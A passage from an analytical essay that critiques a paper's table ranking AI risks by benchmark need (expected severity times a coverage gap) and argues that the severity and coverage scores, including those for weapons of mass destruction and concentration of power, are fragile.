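| Concentration of power | 65% | 20 | 13 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 16 | 3 | 112 |
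| Gradual loss of human control | 60% | 50 | 30 | 7 | 90 |
| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 8 | 45 |

Loss of control has the highest expected severity, but it ranks fourth by need because, by the paper's assessment, existing benchmarks already covered much of it. Ranking by need is a better way to choose the next test than ranking by harm alone, because a very serious risk may already have good tests.

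The scores themselves are much less convincing. On this scale, easier access to weapons of mass destruction is only three times as severe as one-sided news feeds. If it were more than 15 times as severe, it would move from last place in the table to first, and many people would consider even 15 times an understatement. The severity scores also describe a median scenario, so they leave out rarer and much larger disasters.

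The coverage scores are just as influential. The authors gave weapons of mass destruction a coverage score of 8 out of 10 based on a single benchmark, which tests hazardous knowledge. Later, in the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners got little measurable help from AI models that did well on written biology tests. If that result justifies lowering the coverage score to 2, the need for a new benchmark rises from 45 to 180, second only to news feeds.

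The paper describes its judgments as subjective, but even with better judgments, the formula would ignore how much of the harm a new test could help to prevent. The paper rates the concentration of power as impossible to assess with existing benchmarks, which gives it a coverage score of 0 and the largest possible multiplier. It proposes tracking how many companies make the best-performing models. This index could show that power was becoming more concentrated, but governments would still need other means to prevent it. A team using the formula should therefore also multiply by the share of the harm that a new test could realistically help to prevent.
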